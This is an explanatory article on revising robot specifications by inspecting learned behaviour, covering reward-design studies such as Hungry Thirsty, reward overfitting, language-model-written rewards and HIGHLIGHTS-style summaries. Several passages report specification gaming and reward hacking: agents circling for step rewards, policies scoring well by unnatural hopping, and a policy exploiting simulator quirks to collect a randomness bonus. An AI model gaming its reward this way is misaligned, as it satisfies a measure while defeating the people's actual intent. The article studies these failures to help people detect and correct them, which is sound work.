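# Revising a robot's specification by inspecting its learned behaviour and counterexamples

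## What the loop is and where the idea comes from

Revising a specification by inspection is an iterative way of teaching a robot. A person writes a specification of a task, the robot learns a behaviour from it, and the person inspects parts of that behaviour and revises the specification where the result differs from what they wanted. In the fuller version, the robot also estimates what the person currently believes about the robot, and uses that estimate to choose which behaviours to show. Over repeated rounds, the person corrects both the specification and their own understanding of how the robot behaves. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this loop separately.

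The method is needed because a specification does not always match the person's intent. Intent is what the person wants the robot to do, whether or not they have written it down, and the specification is the written statement that the robot learns from. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that some tasks are fairly easy to describe exactly, such as picking the tiles of a picture puzzle that contain a traffic light. For many others, people struggle to put the nuances of what they want into mathematical language.

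### Rewards and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (for a robot arm, its joint angles, the position of the cup and the objects nearby), a set of actions $A$, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$.

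A policy $\pi$ is a rule from states to actions. The robot searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

and whatever rule it ends up with is the learned policy. Conventions differ a little. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, leave out the discount, add up rewards along a finite path, and write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. A feature is something measurable, for instance the distance between the cup and a laptop, and its weight fixes how much it matters. If the person leaves a feature out, its weight is in effect zero and the robot has no reason to care about it. Intent appears nowhere in the formula.

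Reward functions are the most common specifications, but a specification can also be a logical formula or an instruction in words. Below, $R$ stands for a specification of any kind.

### One round

Call the current round $k$. It runs as follows.

1. The person writes the specification $R_k$.
2. The robot trains on $R_k$ and arrives at a learned policy $\pi_k$.
3. The robot estimates what the person believes about that policy.
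4. Using the estimate, the robot selects examples and counterexamples to show. A counterexample can be a situation in which the policy does something the person did not intend (a counterexample environment). It can also be an alternative policy set beside the robot's own, so that the person sees what the robot does not do (a counterexample policy).
5. The person looks at the selection and updates their conceptual model, the picture they use to predict the robot.
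6. The person compares what they now understand with their intent. They either write $R_{k+1}$ or stop, having judged the match good enough.

Four things change from round to round.

| Symbol | Name | Who holds it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_k$ | Specification | The person, in writing | A revision |
| $\pi_k$ | Learned policy | The robot | Training on a new specification |
| $m_k$ | Conceptual model | The person, in their head | Seeing the robot behave |
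| $\hat m_k$ | Learner model | The robot | Showing something to the person, or getting a response |

The "learner" in "learner model" is the person, who is learning about the robot. The hat marks an estimate, so $\hat m_k$ is the robot's guess at $m_k$ and may be wrong. Intent, $I$, has no index because the loop treats it as fixed. This is a simplification, since people can change their minds once they see what a robot can do.

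*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) distinguishes similar nested quantities: the robot's belief about the reward, the human teacher's model of that belief, and the robot's model of the teacher's model. The robot cannot observe what the teacher thinks, so it works out the last of these by assuming that the teacher takes in each piece of information exactly as the robot would. This assumption holds by construction in simulation but may not hold with human teachers. Any version of steps 3 and 4 needs a similar assumption.

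In step 4, the robot can compute where its policy departs from what $\hat m_k$ predicts, because it has both, but it cannot compute where its policy departs from $I$, which it does not have. It can therefore look for behaviour that would surprise the person, but the person has to say whether that behaviour is unwelcome.

### Two rounds with a cup

In this invented example, a robot arm must carry a full cup from a counter on the left of a table to a shelf on the right. A laptop lies open in the middle of the table. The person wants a short route and does not mind the cup passing above the table, as long as it does not pass above the laptop. Three routes are worth considering. Rewards are undiscounted, and the task ends when the cup arrives.

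| Route | Steps | Steps above the table | Steps above the laptop | Total under $R_1$ | Total under $R_2$ | Total under $R_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 8 | 6 | 2 | −8 | −38 | −18 |
| Across the table, round the laptop | 10 | 8 | 0 | −10 | −50 | −10 |
| Round the whole table | 16 | 0 | 0 | −16 | −16 | −16 |

In round 1, the person asks for the shortest path, so $R_1$ is −1 for every step. The robot learns to go straight across, over the laptop. It has no history with this person, so $\hat m_1$ is split between two guesses about what the person expects the arm to do, which are to move in a straight line whatever lies beneath it or to steer round things. The two guesses give different predictions only when something lies under the line, so the robot shows the scene with the laptop, including both its own route and the detour it does not take. The person understands that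 the arm's route does not depend on what is underneath, and adds a penalty of −5 for each step in which the cup is above an object.

In round 2, the robot's object detector counts the table as an object. Under $R_2$ the straight route has a total penalty of 38, the detour round the laptop 50, and the long way round the table 16, so the new policy avoids the whole table.

The person watching this in the original scene wrote the penalty with the laptop in mind, so they are likely to conclude, wrongly, that it is too large and keeps the arm too far from the laptop. They would then lower it. But no value of the penalty $p$ produces the route they want, because the detour round the laptop costs $10 + 8p$ and the straight route always costs less, at $8 + 6p$. Below $p = 4/3$ the arm goes over the laptop, and above it the arm goes round the table.

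If the learner model $\hat m_2$ gives some weight to the belief "it is avoiding the laptop", the robot can look for a scene in which that belief fails. The simplest is the same table without the laptop. If the belief were right, the arm would now go straight across, but it still goes round. Only the laptop's presence has changed, which leaves the table as the explanation. The person rewrites the penalty so that it applies only above the laptop ($R_3$), and the wanted route then scores best, at −10.

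The example assumes away the hard part, which is that the robot had the person's mistaken theory among its hypotheses to begin with.

### Three gaps

When a round ends badly, the cause can be a mismatch between the specification and the intent, between the policy and the specification, or between the conceptual model and the policy. Fixing one mismatch may not fix the others.

**Specification against intent.** In round 1 the robot did exactly what $R_1$ rewarded, and after watching it once, the person could have predicted its behaviour perfectly. Only the specification was wrong, and more training would not have helped because the policy was already optimal under $R_1$. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

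This gap can also arise without a written reward. Merker and colleagues open with a similar case in which a robot learns from demonstrations. A person shows it how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table, concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot later moves uncomfortably close to the laptop, because it cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was just busy with the rest. In their method, the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that attend to it. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this recovered the reward better than random questions or passive data collection did. The work tests the parts of the loop in which the robot chooses what to raise and the person teaches it again. The person did not rewrite a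 specification, and the robot did not estimate what the person believed about it.

**Policy versus specification.** Suppose the person has written $R_3$, which matches their intent, but the laptop was always in the middle of the table during training. "Keep away from the laptop" and "keep away from the middle" then earn the same reward, and the robot may learn either. If it learns the second, the arm will avoid the empty middle and carry the cup over the keyboard when somebody moves the laptop to one end. A person who inspects only scenes with the laptop in the middle will not see this problem. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation: the system keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, which can happen even when the specification is correct. The natural repair here would be to train on more varied scenes, and rewriting $R_3$ would be a mistake.

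These two gaps are familiar. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* distinguishes the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. One gap is between the task and the proxy, and the other is between the proxy and the system's behaviour. This framework does not include the person's beliefs about the system.

**Conceptual model versus policy.** Suppose $R_3$ is right and the robot has learned it properly, in varied scenes, but the person still remembers the long detour of round 2. They may lean over the table while the arm is working because they believe it never comes there, or they may revise a specification that needed no revision. Every retraining can reopen this gap between the person's conceptual model and the policy, since it replaces the policy the person had just come to understand.

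There is some evidence that people badly misunderstand how robots learn. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) selected 20 papers that met their criteria from a reference list of 195 on human-robot teaching. For each, they compared when the robot actually updated what it had learned with when the teacher could see it update. In several studies, the robot learned nothing from the interaction, but scripted gaze and movement made it look responsive. Teachers still adjusted their timing and exaggerated their demonstrations to help it. Dallas, Dallas and Louie call the analysis preliminary. This finding rests on a handful of the 20 papers and is relevant only to the conceptual model.

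*Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) instead divides the problem by stage of interaction, into specification, process and evaluation. Its specification stage can include correcting the user about what the system can do, so it covers the first gap and part of the last.

### The person as an oracle

In most reward learning, information flows only from the person to the robot. The robot asks which of two movements is better, or watches a demonstration, and uses the response to update its estimate of the reward. It does not model the person's own understanding. Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, write that such work treats the person as an oracle, "able to provide a perfect assessment of behavior at any time". Two studies in their review give reasons to doubt this. In one, people could not state a preference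 when the difference between two behaviours was imperceptible. In the other, real teachers did better than simulated ones because they accepted strategies they had not planned for, while the simulated teachers punished any departure from the plan. A person's answers therefore depend on what they have seen and understood, and in the loop the robot tries to improve that understanding.

Mirenzi and Admoni give an information-theoretic version of the complaint. A robot that picks its own yes-or-no question does not know the answer beforehand, so on average it gains at most one bit per round, equivalent to ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick an example that rules out more than half. In their simulations, a teacher who knew the robot's state perfectly needed about half as many rounds as a robot asking its own questions. The advantage shrank when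 four teachers took turns, because each had an outdated picture of what the robot already knew. Messages from the robot, chosen to correct that picture, restored part of the advantage. The simulations test the conceptual model and the learner model together, but they do not test revision, because the reward is fixed and the teacher already knows it.

An advantage of the oracle view is that a robot that scores questions against its own beliefs cannot be affected by a teacher's outdated idea of what it has learned, as Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge. It also avoids the work of keeping the person informed. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, says that communicating what the robot has learned "closes" the learning loop and generally improves teaching. But his group also found, through game-theoretic analysis, that this communication is not worth the effort when performance has little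 room to improve or when the person struggles to understand what the robot conveys. The case for the loop is therefore strongest where the task is hard to write down and the robot's behaviour is easy to show.

### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal is largely the work of Serena Booth, a computer scientist who did her doctorate at MIT and now teaches at Brown University. An early source is her 2020 MIT thesis, *Explainable AI foundations to support human-robot teaching and learning*, in which she argued for a "language of explanations" through which people and robots could pass knowledge to each other.

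The 2022 paper with Sharma and others outlined the loop. It calls for interfaces and algorithms that help the person learn what the robot can and cannot do, let the person teach it by responding, and then help the person learn about the updated behaviour and compare it with the old. The last step turns a teaching session into a loop, and the person with the cup lacked it in round 2. The paper reviews 35 earlier works using psychological theories of how people learn concepts, including Variation Theory, which concerns learning from patterned differences between cases. It does not build or test an interface, and it considers teaching through feedback, preferences and corrections rather than by rewriting a specification.

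*Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents by Exposing Learned Behaviors* (2023) adds the step of rewriting the specification. Booth wrote this extended abstract alone for a conference on human-robot interaction. She describes alignment as a consequence of "iterative design and ample testing", and says she had so far studied how people write reward functions, how to find informative examples of behaviour, and how to present those examples. She had yet to work out how to combine these components so that people can design better specifications iteratively, and how a robot might infer what a person meant from a specification that contains errors.

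Her doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment: Specify, Inspect, Model, and Revise* (Booth, 2024), followed in February 2024. In the abstract, Booth says she studies each of the four activities in the subtitle. She reports that experts writing reward functions often failed to encode their true intent, even in a trivial setting. She also describes two related methods for finding examples and environments that bring out particular behaviours, and the work on how people form conceptual models, which suggests that showing counterexamples of alternative behaviours would help. But she says she concludes "by speculating" about how to combine these so that people can revise their specifications. The subtitle of *Building Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a talk she gave days after submitting the thesis, includes specifying, inspecting and modelling but not revising. The thesis is good evidence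 about the parts of the loop, but not evidence that the assembled loop works.

The idea that the robot should model the person is not on the thesis's list and has its own history; "model" in the thesis's subtitle refers to the person modelling the robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) analysed a game in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting them. In a later study by Yuan and colleagues, which *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) summarises, a human supervisor knows the true reward, keeps updating a belief about what a group of robots takes the reward to be, and corrects them accordingly. In both studies the person already knows the right answer and only has to convey it, whereas Booth's experts had written theirs down wrongly.

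## What goes wrong when people write reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write reward functions for a very small task. The finding in Booth's thesis that experts often fail to encode their intent comes from this study. The participants worked in rounds, writing a reward function, training an agent on it, looking at the result and changing the function. In a survey of 24 practitioners by the same researchers, 92% had used this kind of trial and error for their most recent reward function. The study tests how people write and revise specifications unaided, because the agent did not estimate what the participants believed and no algorithm selected behaviours for them to inspect.

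### The Hungry Thirsty task

Hungry Thirsty is a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between the cells of a square grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. At each of 200 steps, the agent either moves one cell, eats, or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

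The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back to the water.

The reward consists of four numbers, $[a, b, c, d]$, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Not hungry | $c$ | $d$ |

The reward does not depend on the agent's position, so participants could not give points for getting closer to the food. The task metric can be written exactly in the reward format as $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. Participants could therefore have written a correct specification by copying out the stated goal.

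### What the experts submitted

Each session lasted an hour. Participants worked in a programming notebook, thinking aloud, and chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings that control how the algorithm learns). They had to train at least three agents and then submit their best combination. On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. The "experts" were mostly graduate students. The group had 17 PhD students, 5 master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher.

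Food and water moved to new corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for all 12 possible placements. To check this, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy from the rules of the task instead of learning it from experience, so poor training could not make a reward fail the check. They called a reward valid for a placement if its best policy scored as well on the task metric as the best policy for $[0, 0, 1, 1]$.

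With food and water on adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards (83%) were valid. With food and water on opposite corners, only 14 (47%) were, and the other 16 participants had specified a different task from the one they were given. Participants also did better on a smaller grid. The first 12 used a 6 × 6 grid, and 4 of them wrote a reward that was valid for opposite corners. After seeing them struggle, the researchers reduced the grid to 4 × 4, and 10 of the remaining 18 succeeded.

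Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and the 16 invalid rewards fit that explanation.

Almost all participants (97%) also shaped their rewards, meaning they added points for intermediate steps, such as no longer being thirsty, to help the agent learn. Shaping is often necessary when an untrained agent would hardly ever succeed. Here it was unnecessary, and it gave participants more values that they could set incorrectly.

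### Scoring states by how good they are

From the transcripts, Booth and colleagues attribute the invalid rewards mainly to participants ranking the four states from best to worst and giving each a number to match, which happened in 83% of the sessions. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst. The best policy for the resulting reward, $[-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0]$, is to stand at the water and drink forever. P28 ranked the states in the same way and decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to one of the middle ones.

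Even a sensible ranking of states can make a bad reward function, because a reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. A mediocre state that the agent can occupy indefinitely may yield more total reward than an excellent one that it reaches only occasionally. Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. Knox and Stone had found the same short-sighted approach in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

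This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If 25 of the 30 participants scored states by goodness and only 16 submitted an invalid reward, then at least 9 of the 14 successful participants did so too. Whether scoring this way does harm depends on the particular numbers and on the distance between the food and the water.

For example, participant P23's reward, $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]$, is valid when food and water are on adjacent corners, but when they are on opposite corners, its best policy leaves the agent hungry but not thirsty. Booth and colleagues report this result without the arithmetic, so the simplified calculation below is not theirs. It compares two strategies by their average reward per step over a long run on the 4 × 4 grid, where food and water are 3 to 9 steps apart, depending on their corners.

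An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step earns 0.5 per step if each drink prevents thirst for that step. If thirst can return within the same step, one step in ten earns −0.05 instead, and the average is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.445$.

**Fetching food.** The agent leaves the water, walks $d$ steps to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, walks back and drinks. If it becomes thirsty on the way out, it turns round, since it could not eat anyway. Let $x = 0.9^d$ be the chance that it reaches the food before becoming thirsty. Thirst comes 10 steps after leaving the water on average, the walk back takes $10(1-x)$ steps on average, and the drink takes one. A trip therefore lasts $21 - 10x$ steps, and the agent spends $10x$ of them eating. The reward for a trip is

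$$\underbrace{4.45}_{\text{until thirsty}} + \underbrace{5.05x}_{\text{extra for eating}} - \underbrace{0.5(1-x)}_{\text{walk back}} + \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{drink}} = 4.45 + 5.55x.$$

The first term, nine steps at 0.5 and one at −0.05, is what the agent would earn before turning back if it never ate. Dividing the total by the length of the trip gives the average reward per step.

| Distance from water to food | Chance of reaching the food | Reward per step, fetching food | Reward per step, staying at the water | Share of steps not hungry when fetching |
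|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 73% | 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 53% |
| 9 steps | 39% | 0.39 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 23% |

At a distance of 3 steps, fetching food earns more reward, and the agent does what P23 wanted. At 9 steps, staying at the water earns more, even though the agent is then always hungry. The two strategies earn the same reward somewhere between 5 and 7 steps.

The calculation considers only these two strategies. It ignores the 200-step limit and discounting, whereas the validity check used the participant's own discount factor. The possibility of becoming thirsty on the way out does matter, because without it fetching food would earn 0.67 at distance 3 and 0.48 at distance 9, and the second figure is too close to the value of staying to show which strategy is better.

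Changing one number would repair P23's reward in this comparison. If $b$, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, is 0 instead of 0.5, fetching food earns 0.49 per step at distance 3 and 0.20 at distance 9, while staying at the water earns nothing. The best and worst states do not change.

P23 was one of the few participants who had thought about how rewards accumulate. During the session, P23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water". P23 added that a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty would make this worse. P23's submitted reward function has both features. P23 evidently knew the principle but did not apply it to the final numbers, which would have required a sum like the one above.

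A person watching this agent could easily miss the fault. Eight of the 12 placements put food and water on adjacent corners, where P23's agent behaves as intended, so a single demonstration there would not show that the behaviour depends on distance. Someone who trained three agents on the same reward would still have roughly a 30% chance of never getting opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that gives a safe way to shape a reward. Adding a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the best policy unchanged, where $\Phi$ is any score of how promising a state is. An agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses that gain when it returns, so over a long run the added terms cancel, except for the score of the starting state. The agent therefore can't increase its total reward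 by waiting in a high-scoring state. P23 instead gives the agent 0.5 at every step it spends at the water, and nothing cancels that reward later.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward function can also describe the right task but work only with the algorithm its author used. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

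Their definition uses the idea of a learning context, meaning an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment. Let $M(\tau)$ be the task metric for a run $\tau$ of the agent, and let $\pi_{R,D}$ be the policy learned from reward $R$ in a set of contexts $D$. A reward $R$ is overfit to a smaller set $D_1$, drawn from $D$, if there is another reward $R'$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R',D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

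and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R',D}}[M(\tau)].$$

$R$ does better than $R'$ in the cases its author tested, but worse across the full range of cases. Both comparisons use the task metric, because we can't tell from an agent's total reward under $R$ whether $R$ was a good choice.

To find out how common this is, the researchers built reward functions for Hungry Thirsty from nine possible values between −1 and 1. They excluded some that obviously favour standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward function by Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state, and ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did on the task metric. They then changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again. To compare algorithms, they used 107 reward functions that participants had written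 during their sessions, all valid in the easy placements, and added three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

Kendall's $\tau_b$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
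| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

How well a reward works in one setting is therefore a very poor guide to how well it works in another. In an extreme case, the reward $[-1, -1, -1, 0.1]$ produced between about 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger over 2,000 training episodes at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

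Overfitting clearly happens, but the low correlations probably overstate how much. The discount factor is part of what the agent maximises, so changing it can change which policy is best and not just how easily the agent finds it. Ten training runs may also be too few to rank thousands of rewards reliably. When the researchers repeated the most extreme comparisons many more times, the differences remained significant but could shrink. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs, but averaged about 139,000 and 15,000 in 30 further runs.

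Booth and colleagues ran every reward each participant had tried with PPO, A2C and DDQN, regardless of which algorithm the participant had chosen. They counted a submission as overfit if, with any one of the three algorithms, a reward the participant had rejected beat it by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy placement, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this rule. For instance, P20 tried $[-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1]$, which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted $[-5, 15, 5, 100]$, which scored 1,031.

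The rule is fairly loose. A margin of 20,000 is only four steps per 200-step episode, and the rule does not require the submitted reward to have done better with the participant's own algorithm, as the formal definition does. Someone who made a bad choice would also count. Participants also had a reason to tune the reward to the algorithm, because they submitted the reward, algorithm and hyperparameters as a package, and a $10 bonus went to the ten packages that performed best. The 68% is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, but it does show that people discard rewards that would have worked well with another algorithm.

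Overfitting makes it harder for someone revising a specification to interpret the learned policy. A good reward may produce a bad policy because the learning rate is unsuitable, and the person may then rewrite the reward even though it was right. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable aid to learning.

### Beyond one small grid

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain, whose task metric is known exactly. A toy task might exaggerate people's failures, because participants had no prior experience of it and only an hour, or understate them, because real tasks have many more things to weigh. Later studies with practitioners are small, but they suggest that the toy task understates the failures.

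In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners an easier task than writing a reward function for Hungry Thirsty: choosing the better of two finished ones, after seeing a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs. With no other information, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The researchers had chosen pairs that differed in scale or that ranked states by immediate reward, so the 65% applies to difficult comparisons. The study tested how well people judge a written specification without a learned policy to inspect.

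In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags, and the reward has eight weights instead of four. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set these weights to match an expert's preferences between video clips. Five of them worked without a special aid. After each change, they could check whether their weights gave the preferred clip in each pair a higher total reward, and they changed the weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The standard error was also 0.20, which with only five scores means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. These participants revised their weights much more often than those in Hungry Thirsty, but they never saw a policy trained on their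 weights before they finished.

### When a language model writes the reward

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write reward functions. The model writes a reward as code, then revises it based on the training results. This automates the trial and error that people do by hand, and some of the same mistakes reappear.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied such rewards in gridworlds where an agent must, for example, find a key and open a door. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect it and completed the task about 5% of the time. They call this reward flooding. As with P23's mistake, a small reward that the agent can collect indefinitely outweighs the goal.

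Their experiments also come close to testing iteration by itself. In one condition, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the success rate and average reward after each short training run and asked it to improve the reward function. On the KeyCorridor task, agents trained on the revised rewards succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 31.2% for rewards written in a single attempt. When the prompt also described common ways for rewards to fail and diagnosed the latest failure, success rose to 86.7%. Success was still 70.7% without the individual diagnoses, so much of the gain came from the general description of failures. The difference between 70.7% and 86.7% could be due to chance.

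Better models need less of this help. Claude Opus 5's first attempts reached 84.2% on that task when it had a full description of the programming interface and the same warnings from the start, and revision raised this to 99.9%. Revision raised the average success rate in five of the six combinations of three models and two tasks and lowered it in the other, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

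The source of the feedback matters in more realistic settings too. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote rewards for a racing game. With human feedback, all ten runs of the full system produced an agent that met the limits on collisions and time off the track. When the system used the model's own feedback, three of ten runs did, and the rewards tended to get worse over successive rounds.

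All of these results assume a trustworthy measure of success, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, gives reason to doubt that assumption too. The researchers compared six automated methods and found diminishing returns from additional rounds, probably because later rounds mostly adjusted coefficients and left the structure of the reward alone. Two of the researchers then watched recordings of the trained policies. Of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine achieved more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies scored about as well by hopping backwards and rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm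 with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters cannot settle what counts as natural movement, but recognising these failures hardly requires fine judgement. In Hungry Thirsty the task metric matched the intent by definition, but here an automated loop could improve its score every round and still move away from what anyone wanted.

### Why more rounds are not enough

In Booth and colleagues' study, 28 of the 30 participants tried at least two rewards, but more than half of all participants still submitted an invalid one. The study has no comparison group that wrote a reward once and stopped, so it cannot show that revising was useless. Some participants noticed errors and corrected them. P5, for example, realised that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty also applied throughout the trip back to the water. But P20 had a reward that worked with DDQN and replaced it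 with one that did not, and the Lunar Lander participants made dozens of changes with little improvement.

A revision can only correct a fault that the person has noticed and understood. The fault in P23's reward function was visible only when food and water were far apart, so more rounds with the two close together would have made the reward function look correct. Showing P23 the agent waiting at the water, nine steps from the food, would have exposed the fault.

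## Finding the behaviours a person should inspect

P23 could have found the fault by watching the agent in each placement, because Hungry Thirsty has only 12 placements and the fault appears in four of them. A robot arm or a car encounters far more situations, and its failures are often much rarer. If a failure occurs in one run out of 100, a person has to watch about 300 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

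Comparing two policies by watching them takes even longer. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, trained two driving policies, one that crashed every 700 steps on average and one that crashed every 640. If crashes are independent, an observer would need to watch each policy for more than 600,000 steps before the difference in crash rates reached two standard errors. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled, and a person who saw both policies in those situations could tell them apart much sooner.

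According to the 2022 review by Booth and colleagues, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) found that people often anchor their view of a robot's competence on their first experiences with it. Sequeira and Gervasio made short video summaries from several kinds of notable moment in an agent's history, and concluded that people needed this variety to judge the agent's strengths and limitations correctly.

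Several methods automatically select behaviours for a person to inspect. They belong to the inspection step of the loop, and no participant in the studies below rewrites a specification.

### States where the choice of action matters most

One family of methods looks for the few situations in which a robot's choice of action matters a lot. A car can speed up or slow down a little on an empty motorway without consequence, but only a few actions are acceptable when the car in front brakes hard.

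These methods use the action value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Reinforcement learning algorithms often learn these values anyway. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the best action with the worst:

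$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

A later variant of HIGHLIGHTS compares the best action with the second best. Two invented states, each with four actions, show how the choice of formula affects which states a person sees.

| Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 0 (one action is disastrous) | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 (only one action is safe) | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |

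Amir and Amir's formula treats the two states alike, although a robot could choose an action at random in the first and usually be fine. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of available actions.

Huang and colleagues also define critical states without using action values. A state is critical if the policy's choice of action there has low entropy, meaning that the policy strongly favours a few actions. This works only if the policy acts randomly when the choice is unimportant. Ordinary training often produces a policy that picks a single action in each state, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs with a bonus for randomness. Even then, they found action values more reliable, because a policy can learn to collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

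HIGHLIGHTS turns the scores into a short video. In Amir and Amir's experiment, the program ran an agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five highest-scoring states, replacing the lowest of them whenever a new state scored higher. Each state came with a clip of 40 steps, so that the viewer could see how the agent got there and what it did next. Important states in a game are often alike, and a viewer learns little from five similar clips. A second version therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state scores higher.

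Participants watched summaries of agents that differed in skill and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first clips of a game, and the version of HIGHLIGHTS with more varied clips improved their choices further. The experiment tested whether people could judge an agent's skill by inspecting clips, not whether they would notice that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

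To look more closely at what people conclude, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each of their two driving policies. For each policy, they sorted the highest-scoring 10% into ten clusters of similar states and used the top state from each cluster as the critical states. Sixty online participants, split into three groups, saw both policies. One group saw the critical states, another saw a one-minute recording and the third saw random states. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy in various traffic situations.

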